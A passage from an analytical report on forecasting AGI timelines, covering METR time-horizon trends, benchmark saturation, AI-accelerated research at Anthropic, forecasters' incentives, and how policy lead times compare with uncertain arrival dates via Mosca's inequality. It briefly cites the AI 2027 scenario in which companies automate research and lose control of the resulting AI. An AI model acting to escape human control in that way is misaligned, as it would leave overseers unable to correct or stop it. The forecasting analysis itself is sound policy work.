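| 8 | 4.0 | 5.4 |

Suppose the number of doublings in a year typically differs from the average by one. A four-year forecast based on three years of data would be off by about 3.1 doublings. That is 11 months at the fast doubling time of 3.6 months, or 21 months at the slow doubling time of seven months.

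Forecasts for AI will probably have larger errors than these. The formula assumes that the underlying rate never changes, but the main dispute about AI is whether the rate has already changed. The studies also cover only technologies whose costs were recorded for years, which leaves out many that failed early.

### What the time horizon leaves out

A trend can continue perfectly and still mislead people about what AI can do. In a January note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, first author of the original time-horizon study, listed the study's limits because he thought many readers were overstating its precision and drawing conclusions the evidence did not support.

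METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was three and a half hours or six and a half. It therefore makes little sense to care whether one model scores 10 or 20 per cent above another.

The choice of tasks may also favour AI. Benchmark designers mostly write tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in a year or two, so they may pick the kinds of work that AI is about to learn. Companies can also use reinforcement learning to train models on any task that a computer can score. To avoid overestimating AI's performance on real work, METR would have to write tasks that are more realistic than the companies' own training exercises, and Kwa says this is hard.

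Success on such tasks also transfers unevenly to other work. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed. Kwa cannot explain this result, which is puzzling because higher-paying jobs should generally take longer.

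Even within software, work that passes the test may not be usable. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to check AI repairs to real programs. METR's *Notes*, a collection of its shorter studies, reported in March 2026 that the people who maintain those programs would have rejected roughly half of the AI repairs that passed. Kwa adds that some jobs are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time, and that doubling a model's horizon does not halve the supervision it needs, since its remaining failures are likely to be harder to fix.

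Time horizons may stop being a meaningful measure for very long tasks. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, but a team can divide a month-long project and nearly always should divide one that takes years. An AI that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task. If it works even partly, the measured horizon could rise sharply without a comparable jump in ability.

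### Running out of good tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, and contaminated when its questions or answers appear in the models' training data. Either problem makes scores hard to interpret. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release and that researchers have documented contamination in many widely used ones. They recommend some tests with questions that are refreshed every month and others with strict controls on who can access the questions.

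As models saturate METR's tasks, its results depend more on choices in the analysis. In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR reported that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent but changed those of older models less. The shortage of tasks near the frontier makes this worse. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original task set, counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models were improving during 2025.

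Most errors of this kind shift every model's horizon together and don't change the doubling time. An error that affects only long tasks is more serious. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham noticed that METR had estimated the length of most of its longer tasks without timing anyone. If those estimates were twice the true lengths, only the newest models would look better than they are. The horizon would have risen from 50 minutes to 13.5 hours instead of 27, and the doubling time over those 21 months would be 5.2 months instead of 4.2.

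METR's estimates could also be too low. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts as evidence that a task is long raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the hardest tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and METR would be underestimating recent progress.

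### Judgement and slow feedback

In METR's November update, models did badly at open-ended work such as designing useful evaluations. Newsroom America reports that they were also worse than people at judging the quality of philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs a clear and fairly quick signal of success. Software tests provide one, but a laboratory may wait years to learn whether it chose a good research direction.

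Kinniment and colleagues also found models improving on tasks that are hard to score, so poor judgement may not be a permanent barrier. But nobody has estimated a doubling time for judgement, as they have for software. Epoch AI found recent acceleration on three measures of capability, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, and warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models cannot use outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

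The gap between tests and real work may be widening. The previous section converted a lag between two kinds of work into years by assuming that both horizons grow at the same rate. Naam reports that the horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. Four months at one company is little evidence, but if this continues, dates based on software tests will be too early for everything else by a growing margin.

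### What could slow the trend

Exponential growth in technology eventually stops, often along an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. On the standard S-curve, the growth rate at any moment is

k × (1 − h/L)

where k is the initial rate, h is the current level and L is the ceiling. If the time horizon had a ceiling of 2,000 hours, its growth at 27 hours would be only about 1 per cent slower than a true exponential's. At 200 hours it would be 10 per cent slower, which would still be hard to detect in noisy data. A smooth chart therefore gives no assurance that a ceiling is far away. Nor does a ceiling on one method always end the trend, because developers can switch to another. They may have done this in 2024, when they began using much more reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

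That switch could be a reason to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Suppose a company uses 5 per cent of its training compute for reinforcement learning, and this amount grows tenfold a year while total training compute grows fourfold. The share rises to 12.5 per cent after one year, 31 per cent after two and 78 per cent after three. After that, reinforcement learning cannot grow much faster than the total. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months does not show the predicted slowdown, though the forecast period still has a year left.

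Data may limit progress more in some fields than in others. In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that if trends continued, developers would be training on roughly all public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Models can make up for this by practising on problems with checkable answers, which are almost unlimited in mathematics and programming but not in medicine or management.

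Money has not been a limit so far. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in part of 2026. The compute in the largest training runs grows more slowly, roughly tripling or quadrupling each year, so the companies can pay for a growing share of it from sales. But revenue cannot grow this fast for long. An industry that earned $100 billion and grew eightfold a year would earn $51 trillion after three years, nearly half of the world's current annual output. Unless AI greatly enlarges the economy, growth in compute spending will have to slow within a few years, and under Wright's law progress would slow with it.

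### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI's own contribution to AI research is the main force in the other direction. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside look at this so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge for the work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

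METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The 1.9-fold speed-up on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, has a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

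METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with what it called substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before if it had no help from AI. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

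Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted details including estimates of algorithmic progress and descriptions of possible bottlenecks. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the matter either, since METR says much of it is open to several plausible interpretations.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason. Nobody credited that speedup to AI assistants, which were then too weak. Anthropic's progress did not speed up in this way until late 2025. Each company may therefore have had the same one-off boost from the same training method, at different times. This would fit METR's lower figure for all developers, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played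 a part in late 2025.

A one-off boost should produce a single change of slope followed by steady progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models could fit a similar pattern of one jump and otherwise unchanged progress, but argues that its more recent internal models do not. Including the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. This change is small compared with the interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the public evidence does not rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, though the redacted evidence might.

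### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

Doubling the pace of capability growth would require a much larger boost to the researchers themselves, and Cotra (2026) estimates how much larger in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability grows through both extra compute and better methods. If better methods used to supply half of the growth and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If they supplied two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast.

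Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights the two equally, tripling output without adding compute requires nine times as much work. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, and gets a range of four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the final estimate to about ten. Anthropic's employees informally put their own speed-up at about twelve, which is surprisingly close, though people may be poor judges of their own productivity.

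If better AI keeps making researchers faster, progress could keep accelerating. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The calculation can also support a more cautious view. If a tenfold boost to researchers only doubles the pace of progress, and the boost must keep growing just to maintain that pace, AI has to improve a great deal for each further gain in speed.

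*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that runaway growth, in which capability approaches infinity by a fixed date, is harder to reach than recent economic models imply. For that to happen, the time it takes to go from better AI to better research to the next AI must shrink rapidly towards zero. That seems demanding, because training runs and experiments take time. Growth can still be faster than exponential even if this condition isn't met.

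Forecasts are extremely sensitive to how quickly successive doublings of the horizon get easier. Kwa notes that changing the one number that sets this in the AI Futures model, a well-known forecasting model, moves the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. There is little data for choosing that number.

### Evidence from Google DeepMind

Evidence from a second company is harder to interpret. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in a November interview, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities and linked it to the company's faster releases.

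More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, because each model may improve less on the one before. And if ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need a lot of help from AI just to keep progressing at the same pace.

Naam's comparison of METR's trend with Google's internal data suggests that AI still handles much shorter tasks in real work at Google than the trend implies. But that gap is in how much AI can do, so it doesn't show whether Google is improving AI faster than before.

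A planner should therefore treat a doubled pace as likely at one leading company but unproven for the industry. Halving the 3.6-month doubling time because of METR's finding would also be a mistake. METR estimated that figure from recent models, including some of Anthropic's, so it already includes at least part of any acceleration.

### Who makes the forecasts and what they gain

Many of the people who know most about AI progress work for companies that gain from optimism about it. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives a better than 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor without human help will exist by the end of 2028. Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose value depends heavily on what its models will be able to do. He says he reached this estimate reluctantly, from public information, so readers can at least check the evidence.

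Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks the problem goes well beyond individual bias. In "deep hype", promoters promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some vague later date. Nobody can show that such a promise has failed, whereas ordinary hype ends in disappointment when something promised soon fails to appear. Investors keep paying, and companies present their vision of the future as inevitable and regulation as obsolete. On this account, uncertainty about AGI helps its promoters, because a loosely defined technology can attract many different backers and survive many setbacks.

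This description fits claims that AGI is near when they give no definition, date or test. It fits a forecast like Cotra's much less well, because that forecast named a measure and a deadline, so anyone can compare it with the result. A vested interest in a forecast is a reason to check it more carefully, but does not make it false. Hype can also help to fulfil its own predictions, since investors who believe that AGI is coming pay for the compute that keeps the trend going. If they stopped believing this, the trend could slow for reasons unrelated to the technology.

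A company may want to overstate its AI progress to investors but understate it to regulators. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic conceded in the private version of the same document that the speed-up might plausibly exceed two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its figures. The factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

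Evaluators are more independent, but they depend on the companies for access. METR disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Complete separation has become difficult, as their own study shows. Language models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of its first draft, which the human researchers then checked and revised.

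### Which inferences survive

The most reliable forecast is short-term and limited to software tasks with checkable answers. If the horizon is 27 hours in November 2026, it will reach 89 hours a year later if it doubles every seven months, or 272 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months. If the starting figure could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the range widens to between 39 and 626 hours. The low end is about a working week, so a planner can reasonably expect that by late 2027 AI will complete about half of the tasks of this kind that take a skilled person a week, unless progress slows well below the seven-month trend.

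The evidence gives much less support to the same claim about a week of a hospital manager's work, or about work where nobody learns for years whether a decision was right. It also doesn't support a particular year for AGI, because even if the trend continues exactly, it is still uncertain which horizon counts as AGI. The acceleration at Anthropic is a good reason to plan for early dates as well as late ones, but it is too recent, and too much of the evidence is secret, to justify replacing the existing trend with a steeper one.

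New measurements will narrow the range only slowly. After six months, the two doubling times imply horizons of 49 and 86 hours, a gap smaller than the usual factor-of-two uncertainty in METR's estimates. After a year, the horizons differ by a factor of three, which METR could probably detect if it has enough hard tasks by then. A government that waits to learn which trend is right should expect to wait until about the end of 2027.

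## Working out when preparation has to begin

A government that waits until the end of 2027 to see which trend is right will finish its preparations a year later than if it had started at the end of 2026. Whether the wait is worth it depends on how likely AGI is to arrive before the preparations are complete. To judge that, the planner needs a probability of arrival for each year rather than a single expected date, and a realistic estimate of how long the preparations will take.

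### Broad timelines

In March 2026 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, that people should adopt broad timelines instead of choosing between short and long ones. Well-informed people disagree by decades, so anyone confident of a narrow range must think most of the others are wrong. Forecasters are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Each of the leading estimates Epoch AI collected in 2023 had an 80 per cent interval at least 50 years wide.

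Ord's forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. He calls this transformative AI, though his threshold is more specific than the usual one. His median year is 2038. His 80 per cent interval runs from 3 years to 100, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of arrival before about March 2029 and a 10 per cent chance of arrival after 2126 or never.

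Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is well known for expecting AGI soon. He forecasts when an AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a stricter milestone than the work-based definition of AGI. According to Ord, Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely year but gives only a 27 per cent chance of reaching the milestone by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10 per cent chance that it will come after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood this forecast would conclude that the milestone could come next year or six presidential terms from now.

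Much of the argument between the early and late camps may therefore come from people describing different parts of similar probability distributions. One person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another replies that it will more likely take ten or twenty, but these claims are compatible, and Ord believes both.

Expert disagreement is a good reason for a broad forecast only if the experts are about equally likely to be right. Someone at a leading company who has used an unreleased model may have good grounds for a narrower one. But experts who all study the same few charts can all make the same mistake, and then even a broad forecast that averages their views is too narrow. Both distributions predate METR's November finding about Anthropic, so both men might choose somewhat earlier dates now.

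### How one group's dates moved

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) records the median dates that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have given over several years for AGI in Kokotajlo's strict sense. The last row of the table applies the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues announced in April 2026.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
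|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The group moved its dates later during 2025 because progress was somewhat slower than it had expected and because Lifland corrected errors in its forecasting model. In 2026 it moved them earlier, after METR measured faster growth in time horizons and AI programming tools became far more useful. Anthropic's Claude Code was earning $2.5 billion a year by February, nine months after its release.

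In August the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again. It also added two ways of estimating when AI will take over programming at the leading companies. One extrapolates the growth of their revenue, and the other the growth in how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain over unaided work doubled every five months, and that a twentyfold speed-up would be enough. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

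Both new methods agreed closely with the one that uses time horizons, but the same three people guessed the inputs to all of them, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks. They tried not to look at the results while choosing their numbers but admit they may have been unconsciously biased. The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down, so planners should not read them as plain predictions.

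Suppose a planner in January 2025 is considering a safety programme that takes four years, and treats Kokotajlo's median forecast as the deadline. The median is 2027, so the planner rejects the programme because it would finish too late. A year later the median is December 2030, nearly five years away, and the planner starts work. In April 2026 the median moves to mid-2029 and the planner cancels the programme.

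If the planner had started in January 2025 and ignored the revisions, the programme would be ready in January 2029, when the current US presidential term ends. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28 per cent chance of the milestone arriving during that term, so the programme would have a 72 per cent chance of being ready in time. Ord was writing before the April revision, so the 28 per cent is probably too low now, but the programme would still have been worth considering. The revisions moved the median about three and a half years later and then about a year and a half earlier, which are small changes for a forecast whose 80 per cent interval covers more than twenty years.

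### When a named year passes

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, describes AI companies automating their own research in 2027 and soon losing control of the resulting AI. At publication, Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Many readers still took the scenario as a confident prediction.

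In January 2026, newspapers reported that the forecast had moved later, as in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared the most likely year given in 2025 with the median given in 2026, which made the change look bigger than it was. It also said that it had never been confident in 2027. Both complaints seem fair, but the project could have foreseen the confusion, since its title included 2027.

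Even a perfect forecaster who names a single year will often see it pass without the milestone. If Kokotajlo's distribution is exactly right and he names its peak, 2028, there is a 73 per cent chance that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of that year. If he names the median, the chance is 50 per cent. Ord expects some people to dismiss concern about AI altogether when 2027 passes quietly. A minister who had justified a safety budget by pointing to 2027 might then lose it just before 2028, the most likely year for the milestone on Kokotajlo's figures.

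Anthropic has taken a similar risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the safety group Redwood Research expected the company's prediction to be clearly refuted by the middle of 2027. AI has advanced quickly in 2026, so the outcome may be less clear than Redwood expected.

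Specific dates are still useful because they let people check a forecast. *AI 2027* gave enough of them that its authors can grade it, and in August they judged that real progress was 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. Officials can make their forecasts checkable without risking their credibility on a single year by announcing a probability with a deadline, such as "more than a one in four chance by January 2029". If that deadline passed without AGI, the forecast would not be refuted, but a long series of such misses would show that the forecaster was overconfident.

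### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have faced a similar problem for years. Public-key cryptography protects bank transfers, software updates and private messages. Its security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any reasonable time, but a large enough quantum computer could. Nobody is known to have built one, and nobody knows when someone will. The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca pointed out that an organisation can be too late to replace its cryptography even while the machine is still years away. This is so whenever

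x + y > z

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years the organisation needs to change its systems, and z is the number of years until the code-breaking computer exists. The y is the lead time, the time from deciding on a measure to having it work.

x matters because spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them later. A summary of US policy by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) calls this "harvest now, decrypt later". Suppose a health ministry must keep patient records secret for ten years, needs five years to change its systems, and expects the quantum computer in 2035. At the end of 2026, x + y is 15 and z is about 9. A record sent over the old system in 2031, just before the change is complete, would have to stay secret until 2041, six years after the machine arrives. To protect every record, the ministry would have had to start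 by 2020.

### The move to quantum-safe cryptography

Governments and companies have been preparing for quantum computers without knowing z. The US standards institute, NIST, asked researchers for quantum-safe methods in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024, so organisations waited eight years for an official replacement they could install. According to *Google Just Drew a Line in the Sand* (2026), a commentary on the change, NIST planned to discourage the old methods from 2030 and forbid them from 2035.

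New research then suggested that z might be smaller. In *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*, published on 25 March 2026, Google set itself a deadline of 2029, citing progress in quantum hardware and lower estimates of what code-breaking would require. Six days later, its researchers warned that a quantum computer might break a widely used kind of cryptography with fewer resources than previously thought, according to Bloomberg's *Google Paper Warns Crypto on Quantum Risk Ahead of 2029 Timeline* (2026). The same day, according to the internet company Cloudflare, a firm called Oratomic estimated that a machine with only 10,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break one common standard.

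In June President Trump ordered federal agencies to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they must protect the exchange of encryption keys in their most important systems by the end of 2030, and digital signatures by the end of 2031. The extra year for signatures makes sense under Mosca's inequality. A spy gains nothing by copying a signed document today, because forging signatures only becomes possible once a powerful enough quantum computer exists, so x, the time the information must stay secret, is close to zero.

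Meeting the new deadline still does not protect every message. A message sent over the old system in late 2030 that must stay secret for ten years is safe only if nobody can break the code before late 2040.

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of the country's most sensitive systems to speed up their transition to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It warned that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Eight large technology companies endorsed the government's advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

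On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies have not named the methods affected or published their own techniques. They say the public faces no immediate threat and the weaknesses do not affect NIST's new standards. Both had planned to finish changing their own systems several years from now but have moved the date to the first half of 2027.

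The relevant z is the date of the first successful attack by any method, but people had planned this migration around when a quantum computer would arrive. Preparing for quantum computers still helped, because the new standards use different mathematics and so also protect against the weaknesses that AI found, and an organisation that started migrating in 2024 has less left to do now.

The organisations that moved early were partly lucky. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that, in separate work the same week, Anthropic found weaknesses in the mathematics behind two of the new standards. It found no practical way to break them, but is now somewhat less confident in their long-term security. If the more serious weaknesses had been in the new standards, the early movers would have switched to the less secure system. Security specialists now recommend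 building systems whose cryptography is easy to replace if it proves weak.

The episode also gives some support to people who would rather wait for evidence. Two companies cut their lead time from several years to months once they had a good reason, so a planned timetable may be much longer than the fastest possible one. But both companies are rich and technically skilled. Otto's sources expect the change to be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money and staff, and the NSA has told operators to identify equipment that they cannot update. Where that equipment has to be replaced, a shorter deadline does not help much.

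### How long an AI law takes

For many AI measures, x is zero. An inspector, for example, can start work the week before a dangerous model appears and still be in time. But some measures take full effect only once equipment or products already in use have been replaced. Suppose a government wants every advanced AI chip to report its location, and needs three years to pass the law and have the chips redesigned. If the old chips then stay in use for another five years, full coverage will take eight years.

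The European Union's AI Act gives a measured value of y for a major law. These are the main steps for its rules on general-purpose models, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build.

| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | |
| Parliament and member states agree on its content | December 2023 | 32 |
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 8 |
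| Developers' duties begin | August 2025 | 12 |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 12 |

The EU AI Act took about five and a quarter years to go from proposal to enforcement of its rules for general-purpose models, or six and a half counting from the Commission's first policy paper in February 2020. If AI time horizons doubled every seven months, they doubled about nine times between the proposal and the start of that enforcement. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

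The Commission's draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added these rules after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, halfway through the negotiations, and enforcement began three years and eight months after its release. The EU moved faster than it would have from nothing because it already had a bill, a negotiating process and officials who knew the subject. This is a good argument for starting early even when nobody knows exactly what the rules should cover.

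Not every AI law takes five years, however. California's SB 53, which makes large AI developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, was introduced about a year before it took effect in January 2026. The state took just under two years even if one counts from the introduction of SB 1047, the more ambitious bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. SB 53 is simpler than the EU's Act, though, and California did not need the agreement of 27 countries. The Act also had some effect before anyone could enforce it, since the Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 and most of the leading developers signed it.

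Preparation can take longer than planned. The EU AI Act's main rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. A planner who assumes every stage will finish on schedule will usually start too late.

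### The chance of being too late

Mosca's inequality treats z as a single number. To use it for AGI, a planner can replace z with a distribution and estimate how likely AGI is to arrive before the measure is ready. The table gives rough probabilities for Kokotajlo's and Ord's distributions. Ord's last two figures, and Kokotajlo's for 2031, are estimates based on the points in Ord's essay.

| Measure ready by | Chance of being too late (Kokotajlo) | Chance of being too late (Ord) |
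|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 28% | about 10% |
| Early 2031 | about 50% | 20% |
| January 2033 | 63% | about 30% |
| January 2037 | 76% | just under 50% |

The two columns forecast slightly different events, so the gap between them is not purely a disagreement about speed.

To find a start date, the planner decides how large a chance of being late is tolerable, finds the year when the chance that AGI has arrived reaches that level, and subtracts the lead time. At a tolerance of 10 per cent, the measure must be ready by early 2029 under Ord's distribution, so work on a law that takes as long as the EU's should have begun around the end of 2023. At 50 per cent, work on the law could begin as late as 2033 under Ord's distribution, but should have begun in 2025 under Kokotajlo's.

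Preparation can still be worthwhile after the date when it should have begun. A ministry that should have changed its cryptography in 2020 can still protect the records it sends after the change, and a government that begins an AI law late may still finish in time if AGI also arrives late. The chance of being too late reduces the expected benefit. In the earlier cost comparison, the $2 billion testing laboratory broke even at a 2 per cent chance that the danger was real. If there is a 28 per cent chance that the danger arrives before the laboratory opens, the break-even point rises to 2.8 per cent, a small change compared with the disagreement over how likely the danger is. The risk of being late should therefore affect a government's choice between quick and slow measures more than its decision whether to prepare.

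The same figures can be used to judge whether waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a government could start now on a law that takes as long as the EU's and have it working by March 2032, but instead waits a year to see which capability trend is right. On Kokotajlo's distribution, the chance that the law is in time falls from about 42 per cent to 36 per cent, so waiting is worthwhile only if what the government learns makes the law at least a sixth more valuable. On Ord's distribution, the chance falls from about 75 to 70 per cent, and a 7 per cent improvement would be enough. Waiting could meet either threshold, since a well-aimed law may be worth several times as much as a badly aimed one. But if a measure would be the same whichever trend is right, the government gains nothing by waiting.

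Waiting may also fail to narrow the forecast. A member of the AI Futures Project said that another year of data should reduce the uncertainty on average but could easily increase it. If progress turns out slower than expected, the remaining probability spreads over many more years.

The event that sets the deadline also varies by policy. Rules on how companies use AI to build more advanced AI need to work before that process speeds up, which may happen well before AGI. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave a 60 per cent chance that, if nobody slowed development, a leading company would by January 2030 rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Such a rule would probably be too late if it took effect in 2030, even with AGI still a decade away.

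A law that limits AI development could delay AGI and so leave more time to prepare, whereas a bank that changes its software does not delay the arrival of a code-breaking computer. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters how their dates would change under different policies, because an official who is given only a 20 per cent chance cannot tell whether any particular action would change it.

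### Hedging against early dates and keeping some long projects

Ord's first conclusion is that governments should hedge against early arrival by giving it more attention than its probability would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. As a made-up example, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of AGI within five years, and that a dollar spent preparing for early arrival does twice as much good if AGI comes early as a dollar spent preparing for later arrival does if it comes later. Multiplying each probability by the relative good a dollar does gives weights of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so a government that divided its budget in proportion would spend a third on the early case rather than a fifth.

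He worries that ministers who hear about the uncertainty will pick whichever date suits them. A mayor whose local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year cannot plan as if it won't, even though experts agree that it probably won't. The mayor also cannot wait for certainty, which may come only with the eruption. A sensible mayor would write an evacuation plan now, and might also start building earthworks to divert the lava, which will take ten years to finish.

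The earthworks correspond to Ord's second conclusion, that some slow projects remain worthwhile. He gives about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a five-year project keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would have without a deadline. It still beats a quick project if it would otherwise do more than 1.25 times as much good. On Kokotajlo's distribution it keeps only about half its value and would have to do twice as much good, which is still a fairly low bar for projects that grow over time. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners who advise governments. This one success shows what a long project can achieve, but it is not evidence of how often long projects succeed, since plenty of new fields presumably come to nothing.

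Some researchers accept broad timelines but still think most people should work on preparing for AGI arriving early. They argue that early arrival is more dangerous, that it is easier to plan for because the world will have changed less, and that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while the reverse is less often true. Ord agrees that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. He disagrees mainly about balance. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for early arrival, while AI safety specialists may already do so much that they neglect projects that take five years or more.

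Long projects also need to be designed differently, because the world would have changed by the time a late AGI arrived. By 2035 the leading AI companies may have gone bankrupt, China may have caught up in chipmaking, and unemployment may have made strict regulation popular. Large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote. A government that starts a slow project now should therefore avoid tying it to today's companies or methods. The EU had to rewrite part of its Act for this reason after less than two years.

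## Choosing measures that are worth taking whatever the date

A government that cannot tell whether AGI will come in two years or in forty can look for measures that make sense either way. Many of these keep a choice open until the government knows more. The Golden Rice study applied option value to the question of when regulators should stop waiting. A government can use the same idea to work out how much to pay now to be able to act later.

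### What an open choice is worth

Economists first worked out option value for decisions about wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can justify restricting an activity. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument for a single tract of land. The owner decides now, and again in a later period, whether to preserve the land or develop it, but development is permanent. The owner won't know what each use will be worth later until the second period.

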